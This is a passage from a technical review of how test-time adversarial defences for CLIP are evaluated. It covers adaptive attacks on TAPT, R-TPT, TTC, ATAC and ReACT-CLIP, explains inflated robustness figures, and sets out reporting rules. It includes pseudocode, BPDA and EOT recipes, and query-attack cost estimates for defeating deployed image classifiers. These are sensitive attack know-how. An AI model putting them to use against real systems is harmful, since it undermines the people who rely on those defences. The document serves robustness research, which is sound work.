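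Sheng and colleagues computed their attacks on CLIP before adaptation, and Xing and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not know about the counterattack. Wang and colleagues are less explicit, but their results suggest that their attacks did not account for the tuning either. With fixed prompts shared between CLIP's two encoders, accuracy on Oxford Pets fell from 41.4% under PGD to 31.3% under AutoAttack. With TAPT, it was 68.7% under PGD and 69.1% under AutoAttack, so the stronger attack did not lower accuracy further when the prompts changed after it had finished.

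ATAC's 80.94% accuracy under attack is too high to be its true robustness, because its clean accuracy on the same datasets is only 60.20%. On Country211, where the task is to name the country a photograph was taken in, accuracy rose from 16.45% on clean images to 65.55% under attack. Many of the images counted as robust must therefore be ones that CLIP gets wrong without an attack. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) avoids this problem by attacking only images that CLIP first classifies correctly.

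Su and Balogh traced this to the attack. Ordinary PGD pushes the embedding directly away from the correct class, so the direction of the push reveals that class. ATAC estimates the direction and reverses it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, built another CLIP defence on a similar directional bias.

To test the explanation, Su and Balogh changed the attack on CLIP without telling it anything about ATAC. The table gives averages over six datasets:

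| Attack on CLIP alone | ATAC's robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, 127.5/255 | 88.74% |
| PGD, 4/255 | 81.36% |
| PGD, stopped as soon as CLIP is wrong | 54.13% |
| PGD that maximises the change in the embedding | 37.51% |
| PGD towards a chosen wrong class | 35.44% |

Accuracy rises when the attacker may change each pixel by up to half its range, which should not happen if the attack is working. Stopping PGD early lowers accuracy by 27 points, and targeting a particular wrong class lowers it by 46.

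### Building an attack through the defence

An end-to-end attack on TAPT or R-TPT has to include the tuning. Let $P_0$ be the starting prompt, $g$ the gradient of the tuning loss and $u(g)$ the optimiser's update. The tuned prompt is $P_1(x) = P_0 - \eta\,u(g(P_0, x))$, which depends on the pixels, so the attack's gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_x L = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x} + \left(\frac{\partial P_1}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial P_1}$$

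The first part treats the tuned prompt as a constant. The second measures how changing the pixels would affect the tuning. To compute it, the software must record the tuning step for backpropagation.

There is a further problem with the optimiser. Both methods take one step with Adam or a close variant. If its running averages start afresh for each image, the first Adam update is

$$u(g) = \frac{g}{|g| + 10^{-8}}$$

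using Adam's usual small constant. This is almost exactly the sign of $g$. R-TPT's learning rate is 0.005, so each number in the prompt moves up or down by about 0.005, however large its gradient. The sign is flat everywhere except near zero, so an exact derivative reports that the pixels have almost no influence on the tuning. That is gradient masking, even though every operation has a derivative.

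*Backward pass differentiable approximation* (BPDA), a technique from Athalye and colleagues, avoids this problem by computing gradients through a smooth substitute for the real step. For Adam's first step, a reasonable substitute is plain gradient descent, scaled so that the prompt moves by a similar amount. BPDA also works for image operations such as posterising, which some random views may include. If an operation changes the image only slightly, its substitute can return the input unchanged.

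Because the views are random, the attack also needs EOT, which here averages gradients over $M$ independent draws $t_k$ of the defence's randomness:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[L(f_t(x), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\nabla_x L(f_{t_k}(x), y)$$

For R-TPT, one EOT draw is a full set of 64 views. R-TPT's own averaging over those views is part of the defended model, and EOT averages again over new sets of views. ATAC uses fixed flips and rotations, so it does not need EOT.

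A hard gate is either open or closed and gives no gradient. Su and Balogh replaced it with a sigmoid, $\sigma(40(\tau - \tau^*))$, where $\tau^*$ is the threshold. At 0.1 above the threshold the sigmoid is 0.98, so it behaves almost like the real gate. Further away the sigmoid is nearly flat and gives little gradient, so they also added $\tau$ to the attack's loss, with a positive or negative sign, to let the attack move towards the threshold from either side.

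An attacker can exploit a gate either by fooling CLIP as usual without triggering the correction, or by deliberately triggering the correction and fooling the corrected model. The second approach can work even on an image that CLIP classifies correctly, because an unnecessary correction may cause the error.

The pseudocode below applies these ideas to R-TPT. It attacks an image $x$ with correct label $y$:

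```
delta = random change within the budget
repeat 100 times:
    total = 0
    repeat 4 times:                              # EOT
        views = x + delta, and 63 random views of it
        z     = image_encoder(views)
        keep  = lowest-entropy views under prompt P0
        g     = gradient of mean entropy(keep) with respect to P0
        P1    = P0 - 0.005 * adam_first_step(g)
                # BPDA: in the backward pass, use c * g
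                # in place of adam_first_step(g)
        w     = softmax(mean similarity of each view
                        to its nearest neighbours)
        p     = sum of w[i] * prediction(z[i], P1)
        total = total + gradient of -log p[y]
                        with respect to delta
    delta = project(delta + step_size * sign(total))
test x + delta on the real defence with new random views
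```

The attack treats the selection of low-entropy views and nearest neighbours as constant within each draw, and repeats the selection for the next draw. Since the defence is random, the evaluator should test each finished image several times and report the average accuracy.

The computation is slow but manageable. Sheng and colleagues report that R-TPT takes 0.58 seconds per image on an RTX 3090 graphics card. If backpropagation triples the time per draw, 100 steps with four draws each take about 700 seconds per image, or roughly 190 hours for 1,000 images. Using 16 views reduces this to about 67 hours and lowers the defence's robust accuracy by only one point on UCF101, a dataset of human actions, so a 16-view version is a fair test in its own right.

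Most images may not need the full attack. Tuning adds so little to R-TPT that an evaluator can first attack the weighted average with the prompt fixed at $P_0$, using 20 steps and one draw, which takes at most ten hours for 1,000 images. The evaluator then needs to test every attacked image against the complete defence, and run the full attack only on those the defence still classifies correctly.

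### What adaptive attacks have found

Earlier test-time defences for ordinary image classifiers have a poor record. Xing and colleagues themselves cite a 2022 evaluation by Croce and others as evidence that attacks designed for such defences can get around them. Xing and colleagues also outline an attack on TTC, in which PGD takes gradients through a one-step approximation of the counterattack, but they give no results for it.

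Su and Balogh ran adaptive attacks on TTC and ATAC, with ten steps at 4/255. The table gives averages over six datasets:

| Attack | TTC | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on CLIP alone | 16.46% | 76.67% |
| Adaptive, avoiding the correction | 2.78% | 24.25% |
| Adaptive, triggering the correction | 1.28% | 7.21% |

TTC loses nearly all its robustness, and ATAC loses more than 90%. Both defences are less robust when the attacker triggers the correction than when the attacker prevents it. For ATAC, this is probably because fooling CLIP in the usual way makes the five differences more consistent, which makes it harder to keep the gate closed.

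Su and Balogh describe the remaining 7.21% as "nontrivial robustness". Every adaptive result is a multiple of 1/240, which suggests 240 images per dataset. The 95% interval for the average would then be roughly ±1.3 points, so chance alone does not explain the 7.21%. But ten steps is a short attack, and the two adaptive attacks may break different images. Counting only the images still classified correctly under both, then running 100 steps with restarts, would probably lower the figure. Su and Balogh also count it as a benefit that attacking ATAC is slower, but the attack takes only 0.65 seconds per image, which would hardly deter anyone.

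Su and Balogh list a counterattack budget of 2/255 for their adaptive test of TTC, compared with 4/255 in their main test. If only the attack's internal copy of TTC used the smaller budget, the attack succeeded even though that copy didn't match the actual defence. If the defence used it too, part of the drop in robustness may come from weakening TTC.

*TAPT* reports much better results under adaptive attack, but the attacks were too weak for those results to be reliable estimates of true robustness. Its supplement gives average accuracy of 50.1% under a "defence-aware" attack and 46.3% under a "white-box" attack, over the same 11 datasets as the main results.

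The defence-aware attack uses DI, which varies the input during the attack so that the result transfers better to other models. It does not use TAPT's loss or tuned prompts. Its scores on Caltech101 and Oxford Flowers, 80.5% and 51.1%, are identical to those in the main results, where Wang and colleagues list DI as a black-box attack, so the two are probably the same experiment.

The white-box attack maximises CLIP's classification loss together with TAPT's alignment loss, which compares embeddings with stored values. It omits the entropy loss, which improved robustness more than the alignment loss did in Wang and colleagues' own ablation. They do not say whether the attack computes gradients through the tuning step or averages over random views, or how many steps it takes. Accuracy on Caltech101 was 76.4% under this attack, only 2.6 points lower than under ordinary PGD.

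Wang and colleagues also say that the attack converged much more slowly, which they present as a dilemma for attackers. Slow convergence is a reason to run an attack for longer, so the 46.3% is a loose upper bound. An attack like the one above, adapted to TAPT's loss and prompts, would be a much better test.

Sheng and colleagues test R-TPT against attacks that use other losses and other text prompts, but they report no attack computed through the method's tuning and averaging steps. R-TPT still scores well in later comparisons, such as *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), where it has 82.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the paper's own defence has 53.7%. Malik and colleagues list an "EOT-PGD" attack for a combination of R-TPT and TTC, but their stated procedure computes adversarial images on CLIP before any defence runs, so averaging the gradients does not account for the defence's random views.

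*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* (ICML 2026) is the broadest test. It examined six recent test-time defences for CLIP and found that all six fail under basic adaptive attacks. Their shared weakness is that each relies on a measurement to tell clean images from adversarial ones and decide whether to change CLIP's prediction. TTC's $\tau$ and ATAC's $\tau$ are such measurements.

The paper's own attack, CLIP-MAD (Manipulating Assumed Difference), targets that measurement. It produces a wider range of adversarial images, so they no longer differ from clean images in the way the defence assumes. CLIP-MAD avoids computing full gradients through the defence, and an evaluator can add it to an existing attack. Across 13 datasets, it markedly reduced the robustness of several kinds of defence.

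Malik and colleagues' gate also depends on such a measurement. Strong noise separates clean from adversarial images well when the attacker ignores the gate, but an attacker could add a penalty for moving too far under that noise. R-TPT has no gate, but its weights depend on a similar assumption, that an attacked original lies apart from its views, and an attack could try to keep them together.

### Attackers who do not know the defence

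Malik and colleagues justify attacking only the public backbone by arguing that real attackers rely on published models and are "unaware of the deployed defense". Sheng and colleagues give the same reason, and add that most companies using CLIP choose from a small number of open versions. An attacker can therefore easily obtain the backbone, but may have no way of knowing what the company has added to it.

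This situation is plausible, but the protection then depends partly on secrecy. The code for TTC and R-TPT is public, and an attacker who suspects a test-time defence could try several known ones offline. A company would also lose its protection if an employee or a technical report revealed the method. Adversarial training does not have this problem, because its evaluations assume that the attacker has the final weights.

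Malik and colleagues also argue that their assumption is appropriate because the gate only detects attacks, while the defences behind it work on the original image. But the results for TTC and ATAC show that a detector can be the easiest part of a defence to manipulate.

An attacker who doesn't know the defence can also succeed by querying the deployed system with an attack such as Square or RayS. Random views would make these attacks less efficient because the answers for the same image vary, but the attacker can repeat queries and average the results. At 0.58 seconds per image, 5,000 queries to R-TPT would take about 48 minutes. Limiting queries would help, but that is a separate safeguard a company could apply to any model.

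An attacker who knows nothing about the defense and sends it no queries may still use a different attack from the one in the paper. Someone who wants a particular wrong answer would run a targeted attack, which cut ATAC's accuracy by more than half. A test of this threat model should include several attacks on the base model, with different losses, targets and stopping rules, and count an image as correct only if the defended model classifies it correctly under all of them.

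Attacks on the base model also distort comparisons with trained defences. Sheng and colleagues report two results for what appears to be the same TeCoA encoder, since its clean accuracy is identical on all eight datasets. Its accuracy was 13.1% when they attacked it directly, but 32.2% in their comparison with R-TPT, where the adversarial images apparently came from ordinary CLIP. R-TPT scored 36.6% in that comparison. Adding R-TPT to the TeCoA encoder raised the 13.1% to 21.7%, but those attacks were also computed without R-TPT.

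PGD attacks computed on the base model are a poor test of more elaborate defenses because random noise alone can undo much of their effect. Malik and colleagues added random noise of up to 48/255 to every image, with no tuning, gate or counterattack, and accuracy under these attacks rose from 0.01% to 60.5%.

A base-model result shows how well a defended system resists adversarial images made for the public backbone and not adapted to the defense. That matters to a company whose users may upload such images but cannot query the system freely. The figure should carry a label such as "accuracy under transfer from undefended CLIP", along with the attack's loss and stopping rule. The figure is also an upper bound on white-box robustness, but for ATAC that bound was about ten times too high.

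## Checking published numbers for failed attacks and inflated gains

A failed attack often shows in the published numbers, so a reader can spot many weak evaluations without running any code. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a checklist of the common signs. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues turned several of these signs into measurements that software can take while an attack runs. They tested the measurements on defences whose original evaluations were already known to be wrong.

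### When the weaker attack does better

PGD takes many steps and can do everything the one-step FGSM attack can, so FGSM should not break more images than PGD. If it does, Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss after each step for a single image. A loss that jumps up and down suggests that the steps are too large. Steps can also be too small. Starting from the original image, ten steps of 0.5/255 move a pixel by at most 5/255, so PGD never reaches the edge of an 8/255 budget that FGSM uses in full. If neither attack used the defended model's own gradient, poor transfer is a more likely explanation for FGSM breaking more images, as it was for Eskandar and colleagues' prompt tokens.

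An attacker with the weights should also break at least as many images as one who can only query the model. Carlini and colleagues call the opposite result strong evidence of gradient masking, and recommend comparing the two attacks image by image. Random searches sometimes succeed by chance, so a few images that only the query attack breaks are weak evidence of masking. If the query attack alone breaks many images, the evaluator should look for what they have in common and try another loss on them. The evaluator can even use random noise as the query attack, trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images.

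Randomised defences are the main exception, because they defeat most query attacks too. A gradient attack that beats the query attack Square on such a model may still be far too weak. A follow-up test is to hold the defence's random numbers to a single draw and attack that version. If the attack still fails, randomness was not the obstacle, and the attack probably needs fixing.

AutoAttack is a stronger test than PGD, so a model should not classify more images correctly under AutoAttack than under PGD when the images and budget are the same. A smaller test sample or a shortened version of AutoAttack can reverse this order, but neither fully explains the reversal in the results for ADAPT's baselines. Comparing the two attacks image by image shows whether PGD fooled the model on images where AutoAttack failed.

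Another cause, which Pintor and colleagues point out, is that AutoAttack returns the original image when it cannot fool the model it is attacking. This is harmless in an end-to-end test, but it can inflate measured robustness when the images are used to test a different model. Suppose AutoAttack runs on a fairly robust backbone and fools it on 70 of 100 images. The defended model then receives the other 30 images unaltered, and any that it classifies correctly count as robust.

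They found a related bug in the PGD code of four popular libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks), which returned the last point of the search even if an earlier one had fooled the model. For 23% of the test images in one defence's original evaluation, PGD had found an adversarial image and then moved away from it. Keeping the best point found so far fixes this.

### When a larger budget or a longer search changes nothing

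Accuracy under attack should fall as the budget grows, because every change allowed at a small budget is also allowed at a larger one. At 127.5/255, an attacker can turn every image the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing, which gives 10% on a balanced ten-class test. ATAC's accuracy at that budget was 88.74%, so the attack must have failed.

Measured accuracy can rise with the attack budget even when the attack works properly. Small increases may be chance if the budgets use different test images, and some papers train a separate model for each budget, so the points do not belong on one curve. The follow-up test is an attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation, which should succeed on every image.

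Failing that test does not prove that a published number is inflated, however. Pintor and colleagues ran unlimited APGD attacks on ten images for each of six published robust models. The attacks failed on two to five images for five of the models and on all ten for the sixth. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable, but the evidence does not establish this, because an attack that gets stuck far from the original image has not necessarily missed an adversarial one within 8/255. Such a failure is still a good reason to try another loss.

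If accuracy stays near its clean level after one, ten and a hundred attack steps, whatever the attack's starting point, the gradient may be zero. This happened with defensive distillation, an early defence that pushes the softmax outputs to extreme values. The original attack left accuracy at 95%, but computing the loss from the logits instead lowered it to 1%.

As an attack takes more steps, accuracy normally drops sharply and then levels off. FullLoRA on CIFAR-10, for example, lost less than half a percentage point between 20 steps and 100. If accuracy is still falling at the highest step count reported, the attack needs more steps. One defence, an ensemble of networks, had 48% accuracy under ten steps of PGD and 0% under 100.

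Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of attack steps until the result stops changing. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, this usually happens within 100 to 1,000 steps, though they cite a case that needed a million. They also suggest at least ten random starting points.

The loss itself gives a more sensitive test of convergence. For an attack that raises the loss, let $\hat L_t$ be the highest loss found up to step $t$ of $n$. The share of the total rise that came in the last ten steps is

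$$D = \frac{\hat L_n - \hat L_{n-10}}{\hat L_n - \hat L_0}$$

Pintor and colleagues treat an attack as unfinished if $D$ is 1% or more. If the loss starts at 0.10, reaches 2.30 after 90 steps and 2.45 after 100, $D$ is 0.15/2.35, or 6.4%, so the attack should run longer. If the loss never rises, $D$ is meaningless, and the gradient may be missing or the step size badly chosen. With a randomised defence, the evaluator should average the loss over several draws before computing $D$, because noise may look like progress.

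Sometimes the loss rises steadily during an attack, but the defended model still gives the right answer. The attack may then be raising the loss of a different model. Pintor and colleagues test for this by counting the images that fool the model used to compute the attack but not the defended model. One defence they tested compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it. Attacks computed without the compression left accuracy at 51% to 74%, and most of the attacked images fooled only the undefended network. Accuracy fell to 1% once they approximated the compression's gradient and changed the attack's objective.

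None of these checks can prove that a defence works. An attack computed on the base CLIP model, without passing through the defence, can pass nearly all of them. PGD still beats FGSM, the loss rises, and accuracy falls to zero as the budget grows. Carlini and colleagues describe their own checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient", and note that Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the strongest defences at the time, does not meet every item. Pintor and colleagues warn that a better attack may succeed even when none of their indicators shows a problem.

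If an attack passes these checks, the evaluator can then follow the procedure that Tramèr and colleagues used on thirteen defences. They read each paper for possible weaknesses in the defence, wrote a loss to exploit one of them, ran the attack, and revised the loss based on what they learned.

### The flat curve of ReACT-CLIP

ReACT-CLIP, a test-time defence from August 2026, shows how several of these signs can appear together. It extends Defend-CLIP, the method of Brahma and Biswas, in *Defending CLIP via Noise-Induced Feature Dynamics for Training-Free, Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness*. Both methods average the embeddings of several noisy copies of an image, then move the image's embedding towards that average and beyond it. Defend-CLIP always adds the same amount of noise, whereas ReACT-CLIP chooses an amount for each image:

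1. Add weak noise (0.02 of the pixel range) to the image, then separately add stronger noise (0.05), and measure how far each moves the embedding. Call the distances $d_{low}$ and $d_{high}$.
2. Compute $r = (d_{high} - d_{low})/d_{low}$, which tends to be larger for more strongly attacked images.
3. Make ten copies with noise of size $0.03 + 0.042r$ and average their embeddings to get $f_{anc}$.
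4. Alter the image slightly and compute $J$, a measure of how much the class probabilities change.
5. If $r + J$ is at least 0.7, replace the embedding $f$ with $f + 2(f_{anc} - f)$. Otherwise leave it alone.

Clean accuracy is 65.38% over 12 datasets and 64.59% over the nine used for the additional attacks. The second row below is calculated from the results for individual datasets.

| Attack | Datasets | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
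|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 12 | 58.47% | 61.04% | 59.92% | 59.83% |
| PGD-10 | 9 | 58.1% | 60.3% | 58.7% | 58.8% |
| PGD-100 | 9 | 58.99% | 63.67% | 63.37% | 64.25% |
| CW, 10 steps | 9 | 56.40% | 59.69% | 57.29% | 57.19% |
| AutoAttack | 9 | 57.85% | 60.84% | 58.89% | 58.96% |

Accuracy is higher at 4/255 than at 1/255 under every attack. On EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset, it rises from 26.0% at 1/255 to 40.5% at 16/255. Accuracy is slightly higher under AutoAttack than under PGD-10 at the three larger budgets, and at 16/255 it is over five points higher under 100 steps of PGD than under ten. Under the 100-step attack, the defended model is more accurate than on clean images for five of the nine datasets, though mostly by tiny margins. Accuracy stays flat even at 32/255, where it is 58.89%.

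These results are not evidence of gradient masking, because the attacks never used ReACT-CLIP's gradients. *ReACT-CLIP* states that the attacker targets undefended CLIP and does not know about the defence. Undefended CLIP keeps only 0.07% accuracy at 4/255, so a larger budget can hardly lower it further. The extra budget and steps push the embedding further in the same direction, which makes the attack easier to detect and reverse. Step 5 detects 93.2% of attacked images at 1/255 and 99.8% at 4/255.

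The flat curve does show that ReACT-CLIP works against attacks of this kind. Under the same PGD-10 attack, Defend-CLIP's accuracy falls from 46.85% at 4/255 to 10.64% at 16/255. Choosing the noise for each image raises accuracy at 16/255 to about 40%, and increasing the strength of the correction (the factor in step 5) from Defend-CLIP's 1.2 to 2 raises it to about 60%. The curve doesn't show how well the defence works against an attacker who uses a larger budget to mislead it.

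Even without a new attack, the published results set an upper bound on true accuracy at 16/255. An attacker with that budget could reuse the changes found at 1/255, 4/255 or 8/255, so average accuracy cannot exceed 57.7%, the average of each dataset's lowest PGD-10 accuracy across the four budgets. This bound is still loose. At 4/255, around 92% of the images that CLIP normally gets right fool CLIP but not ReACT-CLIP after the attack, the same pattern as in the JPEG case.

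An end-to-end attack would take fairly little compute. ReACT-CLIP needs 14 passes through the image encoder and no optimisation of its own, and every step except the threshold has a usable gradient. An evaluator could replace the threshold with a smooth function, average over several draws of the noise, and try both to avoid the correction and to trigger it, as Su and Balogh did for ATAC. *Backdoor as Probe* reports 3.37 milliseconds per image on a slower version of CLIP. If backpropagation triples the time, 100 steps with four draws each would take about a minute per image, or 16 hours for 1,000 images. Attacks on CLIP alone that stop early or aim at a chosen wrong class would take even less compute, and both greatly reduced ATAC's accuracy.

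### Images that were wrong before the attack

*ReACT-CLIP* also identifies a counting error in earlier evaluations of this type of defence. CLIP misclassifies about a third of the 142,606 test images before any attack, but earlier studies attacked those images anyway. Ordinary PGD pushes each image's embedding away from its true class, even if CLIP had not chosen that class. The defence's correction then reverses the push and can carry the embedding past its starting point into the true class. The earlier evaluations counted such images as recovered from the attack, although CLIP had misclassified them before it.

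Suppose CLIP correctly classifies 665 of 1,000 images, and under attack the defence recovers 590 of those 665, for a robust accuracy of 59.0%. If two thirds of the 335 images that CLIP misclassified also become correct, the total rises by 223 and the reported figure is 81.3%.

Those proportions are realistic for strong corrections. The researchers tried a range of settings on Defend-CLIP and on AOM, an earlier method that applies the correction to every image. At the strongest setting, reported accuracy peaked at 73.5% for 1/255 and 85.3% for 16/255, although CLIP's clean accuracy was only 66.5%. At those peaks, about two thirds of the misclassified images were classified correctly. Almost none were when the researchers applied the same correction without attacking the images first, so the attack must have supplied the information about the true class.

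The effect is smaller at the settings Defend-CLIP uses, about 4.5 points at 4/255. One clear symptom is that Brahma and Biswas report higher accuracy on EuroSAT under attack (37.86%) than without one (31.11%). When the ReACT-CLIP researchers reran Defend-CLIP with their new counting, it scored 19.90% under attack and 37.30% on clean images. Its average over the 12 datasets shared by both studies fell from 51.1% to 46.9%. *Backdoor as Probe* has the same symptom on two datasets, including aircraft photographs, where its accuracy is 22.4% under attack and 20.7% on clean images.

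The fix is to attack only the images that undefended CLIP classifies correctly and pass the others through the defence unchanged. The researchers applied this rule to every method they compared, which makes their comparison fairer than the earlier ones. They still used the same base-model attack, though, which pushes each embedding directly away from the true class, and the correction still works by reversing that push. The rule removes credit for images that CLIP already misclassified, but it does not test whether the defence can recover the others when an attacker avoids such an obvious direction.

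A stricter rule that would suit any defence is to count an image as robust only if the *defended* model classifies it correctly both without an attack and under every attack, with the full test set as the denominator. Robust accuracy then cannot exceed clean accuracy. The rule also covers images that only the defended model gets right, which the ReACT-CLIP protocol never attacks.

### Comparisons between unequal attacks

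A results table can mislead even when every number in it is correct. In the main comparison in *ReACT-CLIP*, the adversarially trained TeCoA encoder keeps 0.40% accuracy at 8/255 and ReACT-CLIP keeps 59.92%. The TeCoA figure is so low that the attack almost certainly used that encoder's own gradients. Images made for ordinary CLIP are much less effective against TeCoA, as Sheng and colleagues' two results for it suggest. The table therefore compares TeCoA under an attacker who knows the whole model with ReACT-CLIP under an attacker who does not know about the defence. The 59.5-point difference combines the effect of the defence with the effect of the attacker's missing knowledge. That second effect can be large, since the JPEG defence had at least 51% accuracy under the uninformed attacks and 1% under the informed one.

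A paper can make the rows comparable by attacking every model end to end, or by showing every model the same attack images computed on CLIP and labelling the results as transfer. Results for earlier defences should also include the strongest known attack against each one. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence that claimed 99% and later fell to 80%, and say new papers should compare against the 80%. The ReACT-CLIP comparison lists TTC with 23.31% at 4/255, although Su and Balogh's adaptive attacks had already left it with 1% to 3% on their six datasets.

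### Small budgets and short attacks

The ranking of methods can depend on the attack budget. In the ReACT-CLIP comparison, SS-TPT, which tunes a prompt for each test image, beats Defend-CLIP by 7.8 points at 1/255 but trails it by 10.2 points at 4/255. A reader who saw only the 1/255 results would pick SS-TPT, even though its performance drops faster as the budget grows.

Attack strength can have the same effect. *Backdoor as Probe* introduces BaP, which edits one layer of CLIP so that attacked images produce a measurable response, then corrects any image that produces it. Its main table compares BaP with R-TPT and other defences under PGD-10 at 1/255. The later rows here are averages over the same 16 datasets, calculated from the published averages for four groups of them.

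| Attack | BaP | R-TPT |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10, 1/255 | 52.3% | 51.2% |
| PGD, 4/255 | 42.3% | 35.4% |
| "AutoAttack", 4/255 | 22.1% | 30.5% |

BaP leads by about one point in the main test but trails by eight in the hardest one. The last row is labelled AutoAttack but uses only the targeted APGD attack with 50 steps, so the full AutoAttack might lower both figures.

The paper also reports a partly adaptive attack on ImageNet, with ten steps at 1/255. The attack adds a penalty for triggering BaP's detector, and accuracy falls from 39.6% to 27.2%. Accuracy is 34.0% with a penalty ten times smaller and 34.7% with one ten times larger. It could be below 27.2% if only images that survive all three attacks counted as correct. The attack's stated objective also omits the correction step, and including it is an obvious improvement that was not tried.

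More attack steps are useful only if the attack targets the right model. In the ReACT-CLIP tests, Defend-CLIP kept about 48% accuracy on nine datasets under PGD-10 at 4/255, and 58% under PGD-100. The attack targeted undefended CLIP, and the ninety extra steps made the images easier for the defence to correct. A paper that reports PGD-100 in this setting may look more rigorous than one that reports PGD-10, even though its test is weaker.

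### Which images and datasets the average includes

An average over datasets depends heavily on which ones it includes. At 4/255, ReACT-CLIP keeps 93.77% accuracy on STL10, a set of ten everyday object classes, and 14.94% on aircraft models. Leaving out aircraft, textures and satellite images would raise its average from 61.0% to 71.9%. The researchers did not do this, and the nine datasets they chose for AutoAttack have a slightly lower PGD-10 average than the full 12.

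The ranking of methods can also change between groups of datasets. In the AutoAttack row above, BaP beats R-TPT by 6.9 points on general object datasets but loses by 9.4 to 25.4 points on the other three groups. Any paper that reports an average should therefore also give the result for each dataset.

Small test sets add sampling error and can make a rounding difference look like an improvement. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, *ReACT-CLIP* reports 15.98% for its own method at 1/255, against 15.97% for SS-TPT, and marks this as a win. The other figures for that dataset are consistent with a total of 995 images. On that total, both scores correspond to 159 correct answers, apparently rounded to 15.98% in one case and truncated to 15.97% in the other.

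### Tuning on the test attack

Researchers usually try several settings, and choosing one by its test accuracy favours settings that were lucky. With 1,000 images and a standard error of 1.5 points, the best of ten equally good settings would score about 2.3 points too high on average if their errors were independent. In practice the settings are tested on the same images, so the inflation would be smaller.

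ReACT-CLIP was tested on more than 140,000 images, so luck is a less serious concern than a closer fit to one kind of attack. The researchers set the formula for the noise using PGD-10 images from Caltech256, one of the 12 test datasets, at 1/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. The main test uses the same attack and budgets. They also compared several correction strengths on all 12 datasets, and choosing 2 over 1.2 accounts for about 20 points at 16/255.

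The same settings worked on ImageNet and four variants of it, where accuracy under attack was 41% to 43% and clean accuracy was 45.78%. This is good evidence that the settings are not narrowly fitted to the tuning datasets, but they may still be fitted to the attack, since every test used an attack on undefended CLIP. BaP has a similar limitation, because it learns its response from ImageNet images attacked with PGD-10 at 1/255, the same attack as in its main table. It would be fairer to choose the settings on separate images and then test them with an attack that wasn't used to choose them.

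### Robustness that belongs to the backbone

The size of a gain also depends on the baseline. A paper could report a 46-point gain on Caltech256 by comparing Hua and colleagues' adapter on a robust backbone with a linear head on an ordinary backbone, but that gain would include the effect of the robust backbone. Comparing the adapter with a linear head on the same robust backbone isolates the adapter's effect, which is a loss of 1.7 points.

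A similar check applies to parts of a defence that have another purpose, such as resizing or averaging several views. Carlini and colleagues recommend removing the components meant to provide robustness and attacking the model that remains. If it still looks robust, something else is probably interfering with the attack.

### What a paper should report

A claim of robustness is checkable if the paper gives the following:

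- **The function under attack.** This includes every part of the defence that the gradients or queries pass through, any approximations, and whether the other rows in the comparison faced the same kind of attack.
- **The attacker's limits and knowledge.** The paper should state the norm, the budget, and any information that the attacker lacks.
- **The attack settings.** These are the loss, targets, steps, step size, restarts, random draws and stopping rule, along with the exact components of AutoAttack.
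- **Evidence of convergence.** The same trained model should face several budgets, including one large enough to reduce it to guessing, and at least one attack with twice as many steps.
- **The counting rule.** Clean and robust accuracy should come from the same images, with the number of images, the treatment of those already misclassified, and separate results for each dataset.
- **A matched baseline.** The same backbone without the module, or with only a linear head, should face an equally strong attack.
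- **The tuning procedure.** Readers need to know which images and attacks the researchers used to choose the settings and the checkpoint.
- **Code and trained weights.** A single command should run the complete defence on an image. Carlini and colleagues report that the team behind the 2018 study of nine ICLR defences spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them.
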